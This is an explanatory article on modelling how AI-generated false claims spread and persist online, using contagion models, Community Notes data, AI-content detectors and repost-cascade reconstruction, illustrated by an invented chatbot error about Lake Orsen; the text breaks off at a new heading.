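# Modelling how AI-generated claims spread and persist online

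## What it means for an AI-generated claim to spread and to last

An AI-generated claim is a statement about the world that an AI system either produced first or put into the form in which it circulates. Most of the concern is about false claims. A synthetic error is a false AI-generated claim, or a false claim of human origin that AI systems repeat as fact. It becomes an entrenched error if it keeps reappearing after someone has publicly corrected it. Researchers who study how these claims spread borrow mathematics from epidemiology and explanations of human behaviour from sociology. Neither field had to deal with a program that can separately give thousands of people the same false answer, and whose developers may later feed that answer back into it as data.

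### One claim, three routes

In an invented example, a visitor to Lake Orsen asks a chatbot why the council bans swimming there. The chatbot answers that a barge loaded with artillery shells sank in the lake in 1943. No barge sank, and the council bans swimming because the lake supplies the district's drinking water.

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers build the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, the training corpus, and then train it further to answer questions. A model whose corpus holds many stories of sunken munitions and almost nothing about Lake Orsen can produce the sentence about the barge simply because that sentence is likely.

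The visitor posts the story on a social platform. This post is a seed, meaning a first posting that wasn't copied from another. Some followers repost it, some of their followers do the same, and the tree of reposts that descends from the seed is a cascade. A week later another visitor asks the same chatbot the same question, gets the same story about the barge, and posts it without having seen the earlier post. That post is a second seed, with its own cascade. Two people can easily get the same detailed rumour from one chatbot, though they would seldom invent it independently.

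Suppose next that a hiking blog copies the story. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, a step called retrieval. The program turns the user's question into a query, fetches some pages and generates an answer from them. On a well-covered subject such as the moon landings, the blog would have to compete with thousands of reliable pages. But "Lake Orsen" is a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist, so the blog appears near the top of the results and the chatbot repeats the barge story with a link to it. The reader sees an answer with a source, although an earlier chatbot invented the story.

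Months later a company assembles a training corpus from web text, and the blog and the reposts fall into it. The new model may now produce the barge story with no retrieval at all, because training on those pages shifted its internal numbers. Taking down the blog no longer helps. People publish text that the new model wrote, some of it about Lake Orsen, and that text can enter the next corpus. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, describes this circuit for AI text in general: many models train on shared bodies of web text and add their own output to them. (Model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when models train over generations on earlier models' output, is a wider problem than the survival of one claim.)

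The routes differ greatly in speed. A repost takes seconds and a search engine may index a page within days, but a page enters a corpus only when a developer next collects text. A platform's users can forget the barge within a week while chatbots keep fetching the blog for years.

### How one posting causes another

Modellers measure how a claim spreads between people with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new postings that one posting causes. R0 is the value of R at the start, before anyone has seen the claim or a correction of it. Each round of postings is larger than the last while R stays above 1, and cascades shrink when it is below 1. Epidemic models give formulas for calculating R from the rates at which people take up a claim and stop passing it on.

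A claim can be posted many times even when R is low. If R is 0.5, each seed leads on average to 0.5 reposts, which lead to another 0.25, and so on, for a total of one extra posting. If 1,000 visitors ask the chatbot about Lake Orsen and post what it tells them, there will be about 2,000 postings without an epidemic. The total alone is not enough to distinguish this from a single seed that spread widely through reposts, which would require slowing the sharing rather than fixing the chatbot.

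R is an average over people and doesn't describe how each person comes to share a claim. In a simple contagion, every exposure gives an independent chance of adoption. If one exposure leads to adoption with probability P, then E exposures do so with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E (Centola and Macy, 2007, *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*). When P is 10 per cent, the probability is 19 per cent after two exposures and about 27 per cent after three, so each exposure adds slightly less than the one before.

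In a complex contagion, people adopt something only after exposure to several sources, or are much more likely to adopt it when there are several. Centola and Macy stress that the number of sources matters rather than the number of exposures, so seeing one friend's post five times counts as one source. One mechanism they propose is credibility, since a surprising story looks less like one person's fabrication when it comes from several people. This reasoning is weaker for AI-generated claims, because three strangers who tell a reader about the barge may all have got the story from the same chatbot.

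Researchers disagree on whether rumours are simple or complex contagions. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) lists gossip beside contagious disease as a simple contagion. Centola and Macy also usually treat information as simple, but add in a footnote that people may not believe gossip until independent sources confirm it, which would make it complex. Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024) point out in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* that the terms have no strict definitions that everyone accepts. They classify a contagion by the shape of the curve that plots the chance of adoption against the number of neighbours who have already adopted. If each further neighbour adds less than the last, the contagion is simple; if the curve stays low and then climbs steeply past some point, it is complex. This is practical because a modeller can often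 estimate the curve without knowing what people are thinking.

### Reach, transmission, belief and persistence

How far a claim spread can mean at least four things, and the same claim can score high on one and near zero on another.

Reach is the number of people who see the claim. If a broadcaster with two million followers posts the barge story and nobody reposts it, reach is large but there is no transmission, which is when one posting causes another. If the story instead passes along a chain of small accounts to a few hundred readers in total, transmission is high and reach is small. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* that popularity, even sudden popularity, does not establish that something spread like a contagion, because a broadcast can also produce it. Chatbots that retrieve the claim add to its reach too, but this is hard to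 observe because each answer appears on one person's screen and leaves no public trace.

Sharing a claim is different from believing it. People repost the barge story as a joke, to ask whether it is true, or to mock it. Others believe it, cancel their swim and post nothing. A count of reposts includes the first group and misses the second. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) criticise a similar leap in public debate, where commentators make sweeping claims about how exposure to false content affects people. Most contagion models cannot distinguish belief from sharing, because their "infected" state combines hearing a claim, accepting it and passing it on. Aiyappa and his co-authors model belief explicitly. In their model, a person who receives a belief from a neighbour adjusts towards it, but also towards whatever best fits their other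 beliefs.

Persistence covers both how long a claim keeps reappearing and whether it survives correction. A claim can persist without spreading much. The hiking blog can go unread by people for a year and still supply the barge claim to every chatbot that fetches it. People may keep a false belief after it has been corrected because they reject the correction or because they never see it. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues study the second possibility for claims of election fraud in the United States.

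Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021, is the form of correction on X (formerly Twitter) that modellers can observe best. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate them. A new note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026). An algorithm then looks for agreement among raters who normally disagree. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), it uses the ratings to place each rater and each note on a single scale of viewpoint, and separately estimates how helpful raters find the note whatever their position. Only the helpfulness estimate counts towards publication, so a note that appeals to only one side stays hidden.

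Once a note passes, X displays it with the post for all users. Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) describe how further ratings can cause a displayed note to lose its status or regain it. X leaves the post itself up unless it breaks the platform's rules. For the Lake Orsen story, this means a note can appear on a visitor's X post while the hiking blog stays unchanged.

AI systems also help correct claims. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have run AI programs that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones the public sees. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, describe this arrangement in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. When users reply to a post by asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?", the system treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note. In February 2026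 X added Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that the language model Grok drafts these notes and contributors refine them through ratings and suggestions. A correction to an AI-generated error may therefore itself be an AI-generated claim, and anyone who labels data has to decide how to count it.

### Where the models come from

*Propagation of opinions on a network* (Ducasse, 2026) traces the idea that opinions spread like diseases to the social psychologists Gabriel Tarde and James Mark Baldwin in the late nineteenth century. The mathematics followed in 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people and tracks how they move from each group to the next. Later researchers applied the model almost unchanged to the adoption of products,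 to riots and to the uptake of Feynman diagrams among physicists.

Daryl Daley and David Kendall adapted the SIR model to rumours in 1964. They divided the population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who tell it to the ignorants they meet; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. An infectious person in the SIR model recovers with time, whereas a spreader stops after meeting people who already know the rumour. This removes the epidemic threshold. A disease dies out if R0 is below 1, but a rumour in the Daley-Kendall model always spreads at first, because hardly anyone the spreaders meet already knows it. The rumour never reaches everybody, and if spreaders convert ignorants and give up at equal rates, the model predicts that about 80 per cent of the population will eventually hear it.

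Neither rule for stopping fits a social platform perfectly. A post sinks down the feed whether or not its readers already know the story, which favours the SIR version, while a user who sees the barge story for the fifth time probably won't repost it, which favours Daley and Kendall. The choice of rule determines in advance whether the model has a threshold that a correction could push the claim below. *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks* (2026) surveys later work that placed these models on networks with a few highly connected hubs and added people who check a story before passing it on.

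A different line of models starts from individual decisions. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, adapted an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation and gave each person a threshold, the proportion of the group that must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter listed rumours among the applications, with credulity as the threshold, since some people need to hear a story from more than one other person before they believe it enough to spread it. A wide difference in spread between AI-generated and human-written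 claims therefore need not come from a wide difference in how convincing they are. Duncan Watts later moved the model onto networks in which people see only a few neighbours, as *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) recounts.

For decades researchers had little data to test any of this. They usually knew only how a total grew over time, and they took an S-shaped curve as evidence of contagion even though advertising can produce the same curve. Blogs, online shops and social networks eventually recorded who posted what and when, along with the ties between users, which let researchers reconstruct whole cascades. Goel and colleagues used as their unit a seed, meaning one independent introduction of a piece of content, together with the cascade of all its later repostings. They also defined structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of posts in a cascade, which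 is low for a broadcast and high for person-to-person spread.

### The order of work

A modeller who wants to explain how the barge story spread and lasted, or to judge someone else's explanation, has to answer several questions.

| Step | Question | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Label the data | Which postings state the claim, and did an AI system produce it? | Reach |
| Reconstruct the cascades | How many seeds were there, and who copied whom? | Transmission |
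| Fit an epidemic model | How many new postings does one posting cause? | Transmission |
| Test for complex contagion | Do people share after one source, or only after several? | Transmission, belief |
| Model retrieval | How often do chatbots and search engines fetch and repeat the claim? | Reach, persistence |
| Test trained models | Does a model produce the claim with no page to fetch? | Persistence |
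| Model retraining | Does the claim grow or fade as models train on AI-written text? | Persistence |
| Intervene on platforms | Which action, taken how early, prevents most postings? | Reach, transmission |
| Clean up the sources | What must change in search results, corpora and published records? | Persistence |

The order matters because early mistakes affect later steps. If the reconstruction attaches the second visitor's post to the first visitor's cascade, it counts an independent seed as a repost, and the fitted R comes out too high. Slowing down sharing then looks like the right response, even though the problem is a chatbot that keeps producing the barge claim.

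The analogy with disease also weakens further down the table. A repost resembles an infection closely enough to make the comparison useful. A web page that a chatbot fetches 10,000 times has not infected anyone in the epidemiological sense, and it can keep supplying the story without a chain of carriers. Wang extends the epidemic vocabulary to training by treating corpora and models as two populations that infect each other, and allows a cleaned corpus to become contaminated again. But Wang counts a corpus as infected only when its share of AI-written text passes a chosen level, so a corpus well below that level can still contain the hiking blog.

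## Deciding which posts are AI-generated and comparing their reach

People reading a feed can't see where the Lake Orsen story came from. If a visitor copies out the chatbot's answer, the post is ordinary text and looks much like a rumour that a person made up. Researchers have to infer a post's origin from what other users wrote about it, from traits of the text or image, or from a label that the author or the platform added. Every method mislabels some posts, which puts human-made posts in the "AI" group and AI posts in the other, so the measured difference in reach depends on how accurate the labels are.

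### Reading the notes that other users write

Most of the evidence comes from X, because X publishes the text of all Community Notes. A note usually explains why a post is misleading, and for a fake photograph the explanation is often that someone made it with an image generator. Classifying the note's text is much easier than classifying the photograph.

Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024), in *The spread of synthetic media on X*, searched notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for terms such as "deepfake" and found 682 posts. They checked these by hand and kept about 560, which had more than 1.5 billion views in total. The share of noted posts with AI-generated media peaked above 0.6 per cent in March 2023, when version 5 of the image generator Midjourney came out, and then settled at around 0.2 per cent. Most of the posts were harmless images, often jokes.

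A keyword search misses notes that don't use the expected words. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found that about 40 per cent of notes on AI-generated images never mention AI or an AI tool. A contributor may instead link to a satellite picture showing that the building in the post doesn't exist. Their dataset, CONVEX, therefore combines keywords with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They began with 1.8 million notes that contributors had marked as misleading, up to January 2026, and kept those that refer to an image or video. This left 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries. Each entry pairs one note with one post, so a post with several notes can appear more than once.

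For each entry, the researchers compared a keyword label with the model's answer. If the two disagreed, they ran the model again and took a majority vote. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, 73.7 per cent of entries matched no keyword, so the researchers labelled them from a single model answer. For posts with only a video, the model had the text of the post and the note but no picture.

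Of the image entries, 16.3 per cent count as AI-generated, as do 12.8 per cent of the video entries. When the researchers checked 600 entries by hand, they agreed with 91 per cent of the labels on AI-generated images and 87 per cent on AI-generated videos. They disagreed with 8 per cent of the labels on miscaptioned images (real pictures with a false story attached) and 5 per cent on edited ones. If none of the images with disputed miscaptioned or edited labels were AI-generated, the true share among images is about 15 per cent, and if all of them were, it is about 21 per cent.

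In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used a language model instead of keywords. They collected the notes that raters had found helpful between January 2023 and January 2025 and had the model decide whether each note refers to AI-generated content. A post counts as AI-generated if at least one of its notes refers to such content. This works in dozens of languages, but the label can be wrong even when the model reads the note correctly. The contributor may have wrongly guessed that an image was AI-generated, or may have known that it was and written only that the event never happened.

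The shares reported by Corsi and colleagues (0.2 per cent), Drolsbach and colleagues (5 to 7 per cent) and CONVEX (13 to 16 per cent) do not form a time series, because they come from different years, search methods and denominators. CONVEX, for example, leaves out posts whose notes mention no image or video. The monthly number of AI-generated entries within CONVEX is better evidence of growth. It rises steadily and jumps after the release of new generators.

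### Detectors and platform labels

An automatic detector classifies the content itself, so it can cover posts that have no note, but detectors perform poorly on images from social media. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models on 10,866 images labelled as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real but miscaptioned ones. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

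The detectors have also caught a smaller share of AI-generated images as image generators improved. RINE, one of the specialised programs, caught 74.7 per cent of the images from early 2023 but 39.3 per cent of those from late 2025. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 82.2 to 62.2 per cent. False alarms on real photographs stayed roughly constant. Gemma's figures need some caution because it also helped decide which images counted as AI-generated, although it had the notes for that task.

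A modeller who used RINE to track AI-generated images over those three years could miss a doubling in their number. If 100 such images appeared in a week in 2023 and 200 in a week in 2025, RINE would detect about 75 in the first week and 79 in the second.

A detector's flags are also less reliable when AI-generated images are rare. GPT-5-mini caught 55 per cent of the AI-generated images in the test and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the real ones. In a feed where 50 of every 1,000 images are AI-generated, it would flag about 28 of those and 143 real ones. Five out of six flagged images would be real, so comparing the reach of flagged and unflagged images would mostly compare real images with other real images.

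Text detectors look for statistical patterns in word choice, and they need a fair amount of text to find them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, a study of Reddit, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99. The length rule alone reduced 38 million comments to 9 million. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.95 doubled their estimate of the amount of AI text. The Lake Orsen story fits into a single sentence, which is too short for any detector of this kind to classify.

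In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector called EditLens to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words. They also ran it on posts from 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it classed 6.56 per cent of them as "AI-generated". Nearly all of those must be false alarms. It put 23.16 per cent of posts from June 2025 to February 2026 in the same class. If the false-alarm rate has not changed, at least 18 per cent of the recent posts belong there, and more if the detector also misses some. But people who read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it, which would raise the false-alarm rate and lower the estimate.

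Few platforms label AI-generated posts consistently, although using their labels looks like the simplest way to identify such posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) counts 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI-generated content. Eight of these, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but not X, also have a labelling system. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of four platforms, shows that the labels don't all mean the same thing. On Instagram, either the creator or the platform can apply the "AI info" label, and some posts have no visible label, only the words "Likely made with AI" in the description. TikTok uses different labels for content that creators declare and content that the platform detects.

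Creators who want to deceive won't label their posts as AI-generated, so self-declared labels mostly identify harmless material. The label can also change the outcome researchers want to measure. Wu and colleagues cite work on TikTok in which AI disclosures reduced engagement. Comparing labelled with unlabelled posts would then mix the effect of the content with that of the label.

### How far the noted posts travelled

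The first version of the study by Drolsbach and Pröllochs covered 91,452 noted posts, of which 5.06 per cent were AI-generated. They fitted negative binomial regressions, which suit counts such as reposts, where most posts get few and a handful get very many. The regressions estimate the ratio of the expected count for an AI-generated post to that for another misleading post with the same measured characteristics, such as the topic, the tone, how believable and harmful the post seems, whether it has an image or video, the month, and the author's followers, account age and verification status. By this estimate, AI-generated posts received about 11 per cent more reposts, 34 per cent more likes and 10 per cent more impressions (the number of times X showed the post).

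The newest version, which adds Emma Demirel as a third author, has a sample of 82,076 posts, of which 6,024 (7.33 per cent) are AI-generated. It also uses Gemma 3 instead of GPT-4 Turbo to classify the notes. With controls, AI-generated posts now have 15.9 per cent more reposts, 19.3 per cent more likes and 12.3 per cent more impressions. They have an advantage in both versions, but the figure for likes fell by almost half between them, so a modeller shouldn't rely on any one of these percentages. Without the controls, AI-generated posts have 40 per cent more impressions and 48 per cent more likes, so much of the raw gap comes from what the posts are about, what media they carry and who posted them.

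The first version described the accounts that post AI-generated material as smaller but gave them a higher mean follower count. The description is correct. In the newest version, these accounts have 596,041 followers on average, against 881,884 for the others. A summary table for the earlier 91,452 posts also shows a lower average for them, at 585,671 against 950,660. A few accounts have tens of millions of followers, and the standard deviation is about ten times the mean, so a few very large accounts can raise one group's average above the other's without changing the size of the typical account. Drolsbach and colleagues also compare the full distributions, which differ significantly too.

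CONVEX gives a second measurement of reach, for images and videos. Chrysidis and colleagues add up each post's reposts, likes and replies and call it viral if the total is in the top 1 per cent for that month among images or among videos. Their virality share is the proportion of viral posts that belong to a category, divided by the proportion of all posts that do. It averages 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos. AI-generated images therefore make up about 16 per cent of image entries but about 25 per cent of viral ones. Miscaptioned images, at 0.91, go viral slightly less often than images overall. A single month's figure for images is weak evidence, because only about 20 of the roughly 2,000 image entries each month can be viral.

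The total that defines virality consists mostly of likes. The posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied average about 10,000 likes and 1,400 reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts draw more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned posts do, a pattern they call passive engagement. The difference between likes and reposts matters for a model of spread because a repost creates a new posting and a like does not, even if likes lead the platform to show the post to more people.

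### What wrong labels do to the result

For the first version, Drolsbach and Pröllochs had human annotators check a sample of the labels. The annotators judged 75 per cent of the "AI" posts and 22 per cent of the "non-AI" posts to be AI-generated. If they were right, both groups are mixtures, so the difference between them is smaller than it would be between pure groups.

The correction takes a little algebra. Suppose a human-made post gets 1 unit of reposts on average and an AI-generated post gets 1 + d. The posts labelled AI then average 1 + 0.75d and the posts labelled non-AI average 1 + 0.22d. The measured ratio was 1.108, so

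(1 + 0.75d) / (1 + 0.22d) = 1.108,

which gives d = 0.108 / (0.75 − 1.108 × 0.22) = 0.213. The true repost advantage would be about 21 per cent, roughly twice the measured one.

The share of AI-generated posts changes far more. It would be about 25 per cent, made up of 75 per cent of the 5.06 per cent labelled AI and 22 per cent of the 94.94 per cent labelled non-AI. Nearly all of the increase comes from the non-AI group, which is so large that even a modest error rate there adds more AI-generated posts than the AI group contains.

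But the annotators may also be wrong. Their agreement with one another was only "fair", which in statistics means somewhat better than chance. People are bad at recognising AI-generated images by eye, and can mistake a strange but genuine photograph for a fake or a good fake for a real photograph. The person who wrote the note may have traced the original picture, which is better evidence than how the image looks.

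Suppose, for illustration, that annotators misjudge 20 per cent of AI-generated posts and 20 per cent of other posts. They would then label 20 per cent of posts AI-generated even in a group that contained none. Their 22 per cent for the "non-AI" posts would therefore correspond to a true figure of (0.22 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 3 per cent, and their 75 per cent for the "AI" posts to about 92 per cent.

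| Assumption | AI posts among those labelled AI | AI posts among those labelled non-AI | True share of AI posts | True repost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | 100% | 0% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| The annotators are right | 75% | 22% | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| The annotators misjudge one post in five | 92% | 3% | 7.8% | 12.3% |

The repost advantage is between 11 and 21 per cent in all three cases, while the share of AI-generated posts varies fivefold. An analyst can therefore say with some confidence that the advantage is positive, but can say very little about how common these posts are. This confidence assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to reach. If contributors tend to identify a picture as AI-generated only once it is popular, less popular AI-generated pictures end up in the "non-AI" group and the measured advantage is too high.

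The newest version uses a different check. Three trained coders looked at 100 pairs of posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices matched the label 92 per cent of the time, and they agreed closely with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is an improvement, but comparing two posts is easier than judging one, and the result does not give separate error rates for the two groups.

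The coders' accuracy does limit how many posts could be mislabelled. If each pair contains one post labelled AI and one labelled non-AI, and coders who can recognise AI content guess when both posts are actually of the same kind, their expected accuracy is (1 + p − q)/2, where p and q are the true proportions of AI content in the posts labelled AI and non-AI. An accuracy of 92 per cent means that p − q is 0.84, whereas the earlier annotators' figures imply an accuracy of only about 77 per cent. Correcting for the mislabelling raises the measured repost advantage from 15.9 per cent to between 19 and 20 per cent. The share of AI-generated posts could still be anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent, because the check determines only the difference between p and q.

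### Which posts get a note at all

These datasets also include only posts that received a note, a source of error that better labels would not remove. Drolsbach and colleagues include only posts with a note that raters found helpful. If nobody recognises an image as AI-generated, it never gets a note identifying it as such. Drolsbach and colleagues rate 77 per cent of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, against 62 per cent of the others. This difference may hold for AI-generated misinformation in general, or only for the part of it that people notice.

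The timing of the notes suggests that the selection differs between kinds of content. In CONVEX, the median time to a first note is 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. For videos, the figures are 11.3 and 9.1 hours. Raters then reach a verdict on at least one note for 36 per cent of posts with AI-generated videos, against 30 per cent for miscaptioned videos, and they rate a larger share of the notes on AI-generated videos as helpful. AI-generated videos are therefore over-represented in any sample of posts with helpful notes.

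The delay may also account for part of the difference in reach. Suppose people spot miscaptioned videos after 50,000 views on average, but AI-generated ones only after 100,000. The AI-generated videos in the sample would then have more views even if the average AI-generated video on X reached no more people than other videos. If corrections slow reposting, a later note also gives a post more time to spread before readers see one. The regressions cannot adjust for either effect because they include only posts with notes.

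These samples also contain few claims like the one about Lake Orsen. Of the AI-generated posts in the newest version, 54 per cent carry an image and 33 per cent a video. Only 13 per cent carry neither, and some of those link to a deepfake elsewhere. CONVEX excludes text-only claims by design. The finding that AI-generated misinformation travels further is therefore mostly about images and videos, and applying it to a sentence that a chatbot invented is an argument by analogy.

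### Text on Reddit and LinkedIn

The studies of text collect posts regardless of whether they are false, so they avoid the selection by notes but cannot isolate misinformation. On Reddit, La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of comments they classified as machine-written with those of human comments in the same forum and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons. Machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, mostly by a modest margin, and human comments scored higher in one, the news forum r/worldnews in June 2023.

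Seven of the 26 come from the forum r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, a period that starts before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues attribute the early cases there to older text generators, because the comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. A detector might also mistake teenagers repeatedly pasting the same joke for generated text. The researchers matched comments only by forum and month, without controlling for topic or the author's popularity.

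LinkedIn offers a better comparison because Wu and colleagues could compare posts by the same author. EditLens gives each post a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and a post that scores 0.1 higher than the author's other posts receives 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Across the whole scale that would be about 16 per cent. When they compared posts by different authors instead, posts with high scores received slightly fewer reactions, so the direction of the association between AI score and reactions depends on whether the posts compared are by the same author.

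Ten features of the posts' form account for 92 per cent of the advantage, chiefly length (60 per cent) and the absence of links (34 per cent). AI-assisted posts are longer and contain fewer links, and both features go with more engagement on LinkedIn. Readers may therefore be responding to those features rather than to anything peculiar to AI writing. The LinkedIn data also contain no share counts, so they measure how an audience responds to a post but not whether anyone passes it on.

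### More reposts or more views

Impression counts on X allow a rough check of whether viewers are more likely to repost AI-generated posts than other misleading posts. In the newest version, the average AI-generated post has 1,621 reposts and 2.80 million impressions, or 0.58 reposts per 1,000 impressions, compared with 0.69 for other misleading posts. In the earlier sample the order was reversed, at 0.75 for AI-generated posts and 0.68 for the rest. A few posts with very many impressions can raise or lower such ratios. After the controls, AI-generated posts have 15.9 per cent more reposts and 12.3 per cent more impressions, or about 3 per cent more reposts per impression. That difference is too small to rely on, given how much the estimates changed between versions.

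The larger number of reposts therefore seems to come mostly from more people seeing the posts. Models of spread usually have one parameter for how many people a post reaches and another for the chance that each of them reposts it. The evidence from X supports raising the reach parameter for AI-generated images and videos, but gives little reason to raise the reposting parameter. It also can't be used to estimate a reproduction number, because the count on a post combines direct reposts with reposts of reposts, and only the repost tree separates them.

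## Reconstructing repost chains and reading their shape

X's public data on a repost identify the author of the original post but not the account whose repost the user saw. Suppose account A posts the barge story, B reposts it, and C, who has never heard of A, finds it on B's page and reposts it too. The data record both as reposts of A. Every cascade taken straight from the platform therefore looks like a star, with the first author in the middle and everyone else one step away. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, describe the same practice on Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads, while Facebook and Instagram release only the size of a cascade. Researchers have to infer who reposted from whom.

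### Choosing a parent for each repost

*Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* divides the usual procedure into four steps. The researcher groups all postings of the same item, using the original post's identifier or, for copied text, the wording with mentions and hashtags removed. They then sort each group by time, pick a parent for each posting (the earlier posting that its author copied), and give one cascade number to postings that trace back to the same root.

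Nearly all of the guesswork is in picking the parent. Goel and colleagues, who studied links posted on Twitter in 2011 and 2012, picked the account that had posted the link most recently among those the user followed. If none of those accounts had posted it, they treated the user as the root of a new cascade. Many users credited the person they had copied, and Goel and colleagues estimate that they found the right parent in about 95 per cent of cases. This rule works less well for today's feeds. At least half of X's "For You" feed now comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the follow list often omits the account the user copied.

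AI-generated claims cause a further problem. If the second visitor to Lake Orsen happens to follow the first, the rule merges their two seeds into one cascade. It makes the opposite mistake when someone who follows none of the earlier posters reads the story in the "For You" feed and retypes it, because it wrongly counts that post as a new seed. X's repost button prevents both mistakes by linking each repost to an original post, but people who paste a chatbot's answer don't use the button.

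DeVerna and colleagues replace the single choice of parent with probabilities. In their method, every earlier poster in the cascade might be the parent, and two assumptions determine how likely each one is. The first probability is the candidate's share of all the candidates' followers. The other is the candidate's share of a recency weight, t^(−α), where t is the time since the candidate posted and a higher α favours recent posts more strongly. A setting γ between 0 and 1 combines them:

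probability = γ × follower share + (1 − γ) × recency share

Suppose A has 9,000 followers and posted the barge story an hour before C reposted it, while B has 1,000 followers and reposted it ten minutes before C did. The follower shares are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If α is 2, B's recency weight is (60/10)² = 36 times A's, so the recency shares are about 0.03 for A and 0.97 for B. With γ at 0.75, A is the parent with probability 0.68. With γ at 0.25, that probability falls to about 0.25, so B is the more likely parent. The researchers draw parents at random from these probabilities many times to get a collection of possible trees for each cascade.

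A platform's own records reduce the ambiguity about which post is a repost's parent, but don't remove it. Facebook records which posts a user opened and which share button they pressed. If someone opens B's repost, clicks through to A's original and shares that, either A or B could count as the parent. DeVerna and colleagues describe a collaboration in which researchers and Meta rebuilt about a billion Facebook trees using the share button each user pressed. Those trees show exactly where people shared from, but not always how they came across the post.

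### Size, depth, breadth and structural virality

Size is the number of postings in a cascade, including the seed. Depth is the number of reposts on the longest path that starts at the seed. Breadth is the number of postings at a given distance from the seed, and researchers usually report its maximum. Structural virality averages the distance over all pairs of postings, so for a cascade of n postings,

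structural virality = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Five postings, A to E, make ten pairs. If everyone copied A, four pairs are one step apart and the other six are two steps apart, so the structural virality is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2)/10 = 1.6. If each person copied the one before, four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, which gives 20/10 = 2.0.

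| Who copied whom | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E copied A (star) | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B copied A; C, D and E copied B | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| B and C copied A; D and E copied B | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Each copied the one before (chain) | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

B's broadcast in the second row scores the same as A's in the first, because the measure ignores which posting came first. This is useful when a small account posts the barge story and a celebrity makes it popular. Goel and colleagues rejected depth as a measure because one long branch attached to a huge broadcast makes the whole cascade look deep. Average distance from the seed also misleads if several accounts repost a story in turn before a celebrity broadcasts it. Goel and colleagues' own measure fails in a rarer case, when a long path joins two large broadcasts. The cascade then scores highly, although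 few people would call it viral.

Adding up the distances pair by pair is slow for large cascades. *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2022) computes the sum faster for cascades on X by using the sizes of subtrees. Cutting the link above a repost separates the s postings below the cut from the n − s others, and every path between the two parts crosses that link. The sum of s(n − s) over all reposts is therefore the sum of all distances. In the third row of the table, B's repost has three postings below the cut (B, D and E) and contributes 3 × 2 = 6. C, D and E contribute 1 × 4 each. The total is 18, and dividing by the 10 pairs gives an average distance of 1.8.

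The possible values of structural virality depend heavily on cascade size. With n postings, a star scores 2(n − 1)/n, which never reaches 2, and a chain scores (n + 1)/3, which grows without limit. The range is 1.98 to 33.7 at 100 postings but only 1.6 to 2.0 at five. Two postings always score 1 and three always score 4/3, so for cascades this small the measure adds no information beyond size.

Most cascades are small. In the Twitter data of Goel and colleagues, every ten seeds led to three further postings on average, and about one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 postings. Among those that did, images and videos had a median structural virality below 3, even at 10,000 postings, while petitions scored between 7 and 8. A growth curve cannot replace the repost tree, because the most and least structurally viral cascades in the researchers' sample of large cascades had almost identical curves.

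### True and false stories on Twitter

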